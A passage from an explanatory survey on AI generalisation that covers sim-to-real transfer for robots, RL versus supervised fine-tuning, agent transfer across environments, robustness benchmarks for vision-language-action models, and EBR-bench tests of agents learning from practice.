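| Learned predictions, adapted to new data | 97% | 99% |

Wide randomisation scored zeros because the robot stayed stable by walking on its knees. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure, since the task was to walk upright. With the same wide ranges, adding memory was nearly enough on the slippery floor. Data from the new conditions helped more with the payload, though the 70% figure varied a lot between training runs. System identification failed on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, so the policy was adjusted for a much less slippery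 floor.

On the real robot, the policy with narrow randomisation failed every trial. After adaptation to real data, it succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on an oily surface. Dai and colleagues did not repeat the other comparisons on the real robot, so the evidence that their method beats rapid motor adaptation comes only from simulation.

The method also depends on varied data. When all the data came from one good policy, the network predicted steady walking for a different policy that fell over immediately. Collecting the same amount of data with 320 policies instead of one raised the final policy's score from 0.15 to 0.90, where 1 is best. Having to collect half an hour of deliberately varied behaviour under unfamiliar conditions is a serious drawback for a robot that might hurt someone. Rapid motor adaptation avoids this by doing all its learning in simulation.

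Engineers often discover which training conditions to randomise only when a robot fails. The humanoid in *HuMBLE* (2026) walked well in simulation but stumbled on real ground when its feet landed at unusual angles, so the researchers added rough terrain to the training. Sometimes they have to make the simulator itself more accurate. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot's policy transferred poorly until the researchers added a learned model of its motors.

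Most of these results come from five or ten real-world trials per policy, run by the group that developed the method, which is typical of the field. Of the 185 robot-learning papers whose main claims He and Xu graded, only 15 both isolated the effect of the transferred component and reported how much results varied. He and Xu also found no independent replication that met their definition.

### Contacts and materials

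Walking and flying are relatively easy to simulate. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) quotes a robotics executive, who explains that "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a hammer shifts in the hand and rubs against it. If the simulated forces are slightly wrong, a policy can learn a grip that fails in reality. Ropes, balloons and half-full glasses are even harder to simulate, and Lee argues that most economically valuable robot tasks are more like hammering than walking.

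Lee's illustration is weaker than the argument. It shows a simulated hand that learned an awkward grip by trial and error, which is a problem with learning inside a simulator, not with moving to a real robot. OpenAI's robot hand is also a partial counterexample to the argument, because it learned to turn a Rubik's cube that its developers said they could not simulate accurately. But it needed an enormous amount of training and still failed most of the hardest trials.

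Experiments with cloth provide better evidence. In one that He and Xu describe, a policy trained with randomised images and physics succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real cloth task, but only 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. Other researchers instead changed what they transferred. One group trained a policy in simulation to imitate a supervisor that could see the exact state of the fabric, and the policy spread real cloth over 83% to 95% of the target area. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the methods, but He and Xu conclude that increasing the randomisation helped least. They also expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision, although no controlled study has tested this.

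### Simulations built from real scenes

Engineers can scan the kitchen where a robot will work and train the robot in a copy of it, instead of trying to cover every possible kitchen. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder is highly confident that this approach will win, and expects robots to develop as language models did, first by imitating large amounts of data and then by RL, in this case in simulation. Imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and people can't correct them by hand on every new task.

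The strongest result for this view in He and Xu's survey is RialTo. Its developers scanned real scenes, built simulated copies with moving parts such as doors and drawers, and used RL to train policies in them, starting from real demonstrations. Across eight tasks, these policies were more than 67 percentage points more robust than policies trained only by imitation. This supports Vedder's case for adding RL to imitation, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scanned scenes from that of the extra practice.

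SplatSim is a better test of the scenes themselves because it replaces a simulator's artificial images with realistic reconstructions of real places. Policies trained on these images succeeded 86.25% of the time on real robots, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Reconstruction therefore closed most of the visual gap, leaving a difference of about 11 percentage points.

Randomisation still helps when an agent is trained in a reconstructed scene. *VLK* (2026) trained a humanoid in reconstructed scenes and then tested it in simulation under varied lighting and camera positions. It walked successfully in 41% of trials without visual randomisation and in 90% with it. Randomising only the lighting during training gave 87%, and randomising only the camera gave 48%.

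The main objection is that a scan records a scene's appearance and layout, but not how heavy a drawer is or how a towel folds. He and Xu point out that better images do not correct errors in the contact physics. The evidence therefore supports Vedder's approach well for tasks where appearance and layout are the main difficulty. For cloth, liquids and tools, the approach still needs either a much better simulator or real data like those Dai and colleagues collected.

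## Does reinforcement learning adapt a pretrained model better than imitation does?

Developers can adapt a pretrained model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate examples of good answers, or with RL fine-tuning, which lets it make its own attempts and rewards the ones that succeed. In 2025, several experiments suggested that RL makes models more robust to changed conditions than SFT does and preserves more of their old abilities. Later work attributes much of this advantage to the examples used for SFT.

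### Fixed examples and the model's own attempts

Let x be a prompt, y an answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives that answer. Training minimises one of these two losses:

SFT loss = −(average of log π(y | x)), where y comes from a fixed set of examples

RL loss = −(average of A(x, y) · log π(y | x)), where y comes from the model itself

A is the advantage, which measures how well an attempt scored compared with a group of attempts at the same prompt. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and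 each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on fixed examples, which may be answers it would almost never have given. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on new attempts by the current model, so it mostly strengthens answers the model already gives occasionally. If every attempt at a question fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that question. SFT doesn't have this problem, so developers often start with a little SFT to give RL some successes to learn from.

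### Changed rules in card games and puzzles

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" (Chu et al., 2025) compares RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples, on tasks whose rules change after training. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, a model that had learned to navigate city streets using compass directions had to use "left" and "right" instead. SFT worked well under the old rules but often failed under the new ones. RL, which followed an initial round of SFT, held up much better.

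Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why imitation fails in such tests. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban prompt in training listed the same four commands: up, down, left and right. After SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 98% of the puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4. When Lin and colleagues kept a prompt with renamed commands but scored the answers by the old names, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the list of commands because the list had never varied in training.

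They tried two changes to the examples. One was to give the commands random names that differed from example to example. The other was to include written-out reasoning before each answer. These are the results for the Qwen model:

| Training | Original puzzles | Commands renamed 1 to 4 | Commands renamed with mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
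| SFT, answers only, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

Varied commands fixed the failure on new instructions but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with both, though less reliably with instructions. Across both games and two models, SFT with both varied commands and reasoning beat RL on every shift except five-card hands with one of Meta's Llama models, where RL scored 37% and SFT 23%.

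This is good evidence that imitation can be robust to changed instructions if the examples are suitable, but weaker evidence that developers can do without RL, because the reasoning examples came from a newer Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each game with RL. Their RL baseline was also weak in some cases. The Llama model solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after the best SFT, so a better RL run might have changed the comparison a lot.

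### Robots that have to recover from mistakes

A vision-language-action model is a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA, to pick up an object in a simulator and put it on a plate. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained it on up to 64,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. Performance levelled off at about 16,000 demonstrations, so they used the model trained on that many. For reinforcement learning (RL), they used PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate.

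They report that RL did 42.6% better than SFT on unseen objects and tables. This is a relative figure, and part of it reflects a better starting point. Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable under training conditions, but their detailed results put RL well ahead there too:

| Condition | SFT | RL | Share of training success kept, SFT | Share kept, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
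| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New starting pose for the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

When only the appearance of the scene changed, both models' success rates fell by similar proportions. RL's advantage was largest when the robot started in an unusual pose or the object moved. The planner's demonstrations probably contained no such cases, and the robot trained by imitation tended to carry on despite errors in position. During RL, the robot made its own mistakes and earned rewards for recovering from them. It also practiced across more of the workspace and with more gripper angles.

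More demonstrations from the same planner would probably not have closed the gap, since SFT had already stopped improving. Demonstrations that include fumbles and recoveries might have closed it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations could be more varied than the planner's. The objection to the card-game result therefore applies here too, because this study also compares RL with imitation of a narrow set of examples.

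The choice of RL algorithm also mattered, as PPO did better than both GRPO and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts. The table's results are for PPO, so other RL algorithms may do worse. All the tests were run in simulation on variations of a single task.

### RL's Razor

A model that adapts well to a new task can still lose old abilities, the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. They also trained OpenVLA to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. At similar scores on the new task, the RL versions kept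 much more of their old performance. SFT caused the most forgetting when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

Their explanation is that RL changes the model's behaviour less. They measure the change with the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It is large if the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the original gave often.

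Suppose a model sees a smudged handwritten 4 and has to name a digit, and any even digit counts as right. The original model answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and "9" 50% of the time. Two fine-tuned versions are both right 95% of the time:

| Answer | Original model | After learning from its own right answers | After learning from examples that say "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (right) | 40% | 76% | 5% |
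| "8" (right) | 10% | 19% | 90% |
| "9" (wrong) | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.83 | 1.76 |

Among the original model's right answers, "4" is four times as common as "8". A model that learns from its own right answers tends to keep this ratio, and no other way of being right 95% of the time has a lower KL divergence from the original model. The examples with the answer "8" are equally correct, but training on them moves the model further from the original.

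Shenfeld and colleagues ran a real version of this task. They pretrained a small network to recognise both digits and items of clothing, fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Plotted against KL, the losses from the RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. A measure that gives more weight to important parameters, as elastic weight consolidation does, was among those at the top of that range.

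Developers can calculate this measure on the new task alone, without listing everything the model could do before. But it is only useful alongside the score on the new task, because a model that learns nothing has a KL of zero.

As a control, Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the correct labels that would keep KL lowest, which they could calculate for the digit task. For the smudged 4, these labels would be "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20% of the time. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, which suggests that learning from rewards is not itself what protects old abilities. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

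They could calculate the ideal labels only because the task was so simple, so they did not repeat this control with language models. But they did run a related test on the chemistry questions, comparing four training methods:

| Method | Source of answers | Also learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
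| SimPO | Fixed examples | Yes | High |
| SFT | Fixed examples | No | High |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated at every step. It behaved much like GRPO, so the results depended on where the answers came from. Training the model to make wrong answers less likely made little difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the solution closest to the original model among those that are always right. The proof measures closeness by KL in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit task (an R² of 0.93). They do not know why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities.

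### Imitating as many answers as RL uses

In most comparisons, RL also gets more data than SFT. For each maths question, RL might learn from eight attempts, while SFT learns from one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths questions and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and everyday physical reasoning. The average score was 33.8 before fine-tuning and 43.8 after RL.

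For SFT, they collected answers from two models. One was the same Qwen model after RL, and the other was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model that served as an outside teacher. These are the average scores on the 12 benchmarks:

| Source of the SFT answers | One right answer per question | As many answers as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| RL-tuned model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-tuned model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
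| 50% of each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-tuned model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With matched data, SFT on the RL-tuned model's answers scored the same as RL, and the best mixture scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is weak evidence that the mixture is better, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues did not measure variation between training runs. When they repeated the experiment with a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL scored 42.5 and the best mixture, this time half and half, scored 42.6.

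The larger training sets contained about 138,000 answers, of which only about 40,000 were right. Adding the wrong answers improved the results, perhaps because many of them contain correct steps. The gain from more data does not seem to come from extra computation, since training for longer on fewer answers gave worse results.

Hou and colleagues think the variety of methods is the reason. They had another language model label the method used in each answer, such as factoring or looking for a pattern, and found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods. Models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often on the general benchmarks and solved more questions with them. When the researchers removed answers using rare methods from the training data, the model used such methods less, which supports a causal link.

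It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning. Four of the 12 benchmarks account for almost 90% of RL's average gain. One of them, MMLU-Pro, has questions with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The original model scored 9.2% and the RL-tuned model 45.7%, but the model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1%. A score that far below guessing suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Part of the advantage of RL, and of SFT on RL-made answers, may therefore be that the model still follows the format of an unfamiliar test, which is a useful kind of robustness but not better reasoning.

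The results undermine the claim that imitation can only memorise, but they do not show that RL is unnecessary. SFT matched RL when it learned from answers that RL had produced, but fell 7 points short when it used the same number of answers from the outside teacher alone. This fits RL's Razor, since answers from a model related to the original should move it less from its starting point. A developer who has already run RL once can probably pass on much of the benefit by imitation, while one who has only a stronger model's answers can expect less, at least for models of this size trained on maths.

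### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A model that answers maths questions gives one answer at a time, but an agent has to act over many steps and respond to what happens. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with RL in five text-based environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a game), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). They then tested each trained agent in all five. The study didn't compare RL with SFT, so it shows how far RL's gains extend but not whether imitation would have done better or worse.

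Training on WebShop raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score there by 72.6 points, from 15.3 to 87.9, but its scores elsewhere rose by only 6.3 points on average. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern:

| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
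| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

RL improved the score in 15 of the 20 cases where the training and test environments differed, but most of the gains were small. The largest came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop, both of which involve searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the one trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

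The agent trained on BabyAI did worst, with its WebShop score falling from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and had trouble choosing valid actions without it. This resembles the Sokoban failure, except that here the model learned from rewards. A regular feature of the training environment can mislead an agent under either method. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. RL on questions with one label cut a model's accuracy from 40% to zero on the same questions with another label. They warn that natural failures may look quite different.

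RL generalised far better to harder tasks within the same environment. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The available actions and the wording of the observations stayed the same, which suggests that the interface and the background knowledge an environment requires limit transfer more than difficulty does.

### Training in several environments

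If agents transfer poorly to new environments, developers can train them in more than one. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by about 2 points on average. The largest loss was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

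RL's Razor would predict such mild forgetting, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation because it has no SFT comparison. A model that keeps its scores in both training environments can also still do poorly in a third. The untrained model scored 67.0 on BabyAI. Training on ALFWorld alone raised that score to 72.9, and training on WebShop alone raised it to 79.2, but training on ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7. Adding BabyAI training after TextCraft also cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

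The order of training environments could matter a good deal outside the training set. On TextCraft, training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that this order works better because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little, so the agent moves from an easier environment to a harder one.

They also trained agents in all five environments, either in sequence or with the tasks mixed together. The two approaches gave similar final scores, though agents trained in sequence forgot somewhat more on ALFWorld and SearchQA. Sequential training suits a developer who adds new environments over time, while mixing avoids having to choose an order. But because these agents trained in all five environments, their scores there don't measure how well they would do in a new one.

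### Newer and larger models

All of these studies fine-tuned models far smaller than the largest ones in use. Xi and colleagues compared two sizes and found that training in one environment raised scores in the others by an average of 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. But the effects of individual environments differed widely between the two models. Training on TextCraft lowered the smaller model's scores elsewhere by 0.7 points and raised the larger model's by 6.7, while training on BabyAI helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one.

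A much larger model might benefit more from RL because it succeeds more often at the start, so training has more good attempts to reinforce. It might also follow unfamiliar instructions well enough that a changed list of commands no longer hurts its performance, whichever method its developers use. The results for small models don't establish either possibility, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between KL and forgetting remains untested at the largest scales. A developer of such a model would need to repeat the comparison, with the same number of answers for both methods and at least one test environment not used in training.

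## Do benchmark scores for robots and software agents predict performance in use?

Robotics researchers compare vision-language-action models mainly on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models now succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instructions, objects and backgrounds stay the same and that the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see. A model could therefore score close to 100% by replaying movements from its training demonstrations.

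### Moved objects and new targets

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models do this by changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The models were OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. Changing an object's colour or the wording of an instruction often had a limited effect. When they moved the objects or asked for a slightly different task, success rates fell from above 90% to about zero. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks after the objects were moved.

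When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the robot still reached and grasped where it usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the robot's movements. The robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction. These examples illustrate the failures but don't show how often each one occurs.

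Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, trace the neglect of instructions to the training data. A demonstration pairs a long series of images and movements with a single sentence, so a network can learn to predict the movements from the images alone. The Sokoban model in the previous section learned to ignore its list of commands for a similar reason. Their remedy has two stages:

1. The part of the model that produces movements trains on images and movements, with the instructions hidden.
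2. The instructions return, and the whole model trains on images, movements and instructions together.

The remedy helped, but its best version still failed most of the time. It averaged 27% success across moved objects and new targets, compared with 11% for π0.5 and zero for π0 and OpenVLA. Its success rate ranged from 62% on one group of tasks to 10% on another.

### Seven kinds of change

Other changes do less damage, and newer models cope with them better. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, later used LIBERO-Plus to test a version of a newer model, ABot-M0, that had trained on the standard LIBERO tasks and received no extra training for the changes. These are the success rates for ABot-M0 and three of the earlier models:

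| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 90.2% |
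| Layout of the objects | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

Fei and colleagues summarise their results as a fall from 95% to below 30%, while Ma and colleagues report a fall from 96.75% to 80.03%. Comparing these figures directly would exaggerate the progress, because the first is for the most damaging changes and the second is an average over all of them. The plain average score across the seven changes is 56% for π0, 73% for OpenVLA-OFT and 81% for ABot-M0. Much of the improvement had therefore already happened in 2025, though not for every model.

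Changes to the robot's starting pose and the camera position remain the hardest for ABot-M0. These changes also alter the geometry of the task most directly, since the robot has to work out a new path or interpret a view from a new angle. But the changes may be more severe in some categories than in others, so the ranking doesn't prove that geometry is the cause.

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, has a plain average of 73%, compared with 16% for the original. Part of the gain comes from an extra camera on the robot's wrist. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so the wrist camera's view of the gripper stays familiar. When the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The wrist camera also explains much of the tolerance to changed lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera,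 three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

### Robust because the model ignores its instructions

Models score fairly well when instructions are reworded, but these scores may not reflect any understanding of language. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success rate barely changed on one group of tasks and fell sharply only on the longest tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

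A model that ignores its instructions can look robust because rewording them doesn't change its behaviour. To detect such a model, a test needs some changes that should leave the robot's behaviour the same and others that should alter it. For example, rewording "pick up the soup" should make no difference, but changing it to "pick up the sauce" should.

The "layout" figure from Fei and colleagues also combines two kinds of change. Several models coped well when the researchers added irrelevant objects to the scene, but their success fell sharply when the target moved. The combined figure makes these models look moderately sensitive to any change in layout, when much of the problem is that they learned where the target usually is.

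### Equal scores, different weaknesses

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes what a robot sees or is told, but a deployed robot can also have faulty joint sensors or receive its commands late. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested 22 disturbances, each at three levels of severity. They ran every model 200 times under normal conditions and 13,200 times with a disturbance:

| Model | Normal conditions | With disturbances | Share of success kept |
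|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA did equally well under normal conditions, but their success rates differed by almost eight percentage points under disturbances. With only 200 normal runs each, their true success rates under normal conditions could differ by a few points, but the standard test results did not predict the larger difference.

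On average, blocking part of the camera image did the most harm, leaving the models with 33% of their normal success. They kept 39% when the reported position of the robot's hand was inaccurate and 48% when commands arrived late. Adding irrelevant objects did the least harm, leaving them with 78%.

Averages across models are a poor guide to how any one model will perform. Under motion blur, models kept between 2% and 69% of their successes. Adding an irrelevant clause to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA with almost no successes even at the mildest level, while the other five models kept about 60% to 73% of theirs. Every model did worse as commands arrived later. A developer might solve the problem with irrelevant clauses by checking how the model handles its instructions, but for late commands has to find out how much delay the robot can tolerate.

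OpenVLA-OFT also averaged 73% across the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus but only 49% across the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR. Neither average measures the model's robustness in general. Part of the difference may come from the test procedure, because LIBERO-MOR limited every run to 220 steps and the model scored lower there even under normal conditions.

### Other simulators and physical robots

A model's success on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of its success on another. Ma and colleagues trained separate versions of ABot-M0 for several simulators. The model succeeded 96.75% of the time on LIBERO but only 47.83% on RoboCasa, where it had to control two arms, two hands and a waist through 29 joint targets. In many of the failures they examined, the robot never reached the object, swept it aside, or missed its grasp and carried on until time ran out.

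On RoboTwin, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, the same kind of model was trained on data that included random variations. It scored 85.9% in plain scenes and 85.1% in scenes with random variations. On LIBERO-Plus, which tested the model on changes that were not in its training data, its score fell by almost 17 points. The size of a robustness gap therefore depends heavily on what the developers included in training.

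RoboTwin averages can also hide large differences on individual tasks. Ma and colleagues built ABot-M0 on two pretrained models of similar size, and the two versions averaged 85.52% and 85.50%. In plain scenes, the first pressed a bell successfully in 57% of attempts and the second in 15%, so the nearly identical averages would be misleading for an application that involves pressing buttons.

All of these results come from simulation, so they can't establish how the models perform on physical robots. A simulator can be accurate about some aspects of performance and wrong about others. The racing-drone team's simulator, for example, predicted completion times well but crashes poorly, which suggests that simulated success rates may be least reliable for the failures that matter most.

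Moving to a real robot also changes several things at once. The camera sits at a slightly different angle, the lighting varies, the commands arrive late and the objects have different friction. LIBERO-MOR tests one disturbance at a time. Fei and colleagues define a way to check whether combined changes are worse than the separate results suggest. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with each change alone, and s₁₁ the rate with both. The sign of their measure is the sign of

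s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁

Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time under normal conditions, 60% with a moved camera and 40% with a new starting pose. If the two changes do not interact, it should succeed about 25% of the time with both (0.60 × 0.40 / 0.95). A measured rate of 10% would show that combining the changes adds further difficulty. Even 25% is much lower than either separate result, so a robot that performs tolerably under each change alone may be useless when both occur.

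### Can language-model agents learn from practice?

A language-model agent may make up for a poor start in unfamiliar conditions by learning as it works. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, gives an agent the rulebook, a way to look up cards and a map. The agent plays the opening part of the game repeatedly and can take notes. The model is not trained between games, so the agent can carry lessons forward only through its notes and its summaries of earlier play.

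In the July 2026 report, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over up to 30 games. They stayed far below an experienced human, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones because they started with higher scores in an unfamiliar game, but they were no better at adapting to it.

The agents had two main weaknesses:

- **Wasting cards.** A player's deck serves as both health and remaining time, so losing cards ends the day sooner. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and managed 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 rounds of random play.
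- **Trying too few strategies.** Players build a deck before each game, and the best decks may allow twice as many points as the worst. Yet each model used one type of deck for at least half of its practice games.

Giving the agents an expert's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later reported that a more specific, step-by-step guide had a larger effect.

The July result describes models that newer ones have since overtaken. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, the average performance of leading models has been above the human median since the release of GPT-6 Astra, and occasionally matches the best human. To separate learning from initial ability, Epoch AI now calculates a learning score:

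learning score = best of two scored games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

In July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten games.

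The comparison with humans is imprecise, because Epoch AI could not give the same person one run with practice and another without it. Instead, it measures human learning by subtracting the best score in the first two games from the best score in the last two. People knew that their early games would not count, which may have lowered those scores and exaggerated their learning. The models may therefore be slightly closer to human learning than the figures suggest.

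Astra's sudden improvement relied on a card that avoids much of the game's difficulty with travel and lost cards. This was a legitimate discovery, since the best human player had used the card too, but it made the scores less informative about general skill at the game. Epoch AI banned the card and now reports results without it. The older version would be the better test of whether an agent can find an unexpected solution.

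### How the test set-up changes the score

EBR-bench scores also depend on how much text an agent can accumulate before it has to summarise its history. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when it summarised more often, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference is between two and three objectives, about as much as several leading models gained from practice.

An outside audit by Generality Labs praised the game as a test of play but argued that the set-up held back the models' learning. For instance, agents often left contradictions in their notes, so the auditors suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this without help. The scores may therefore underestimate what a carefully designed product could achieve with the same model, although they may be realistic for a simple product.

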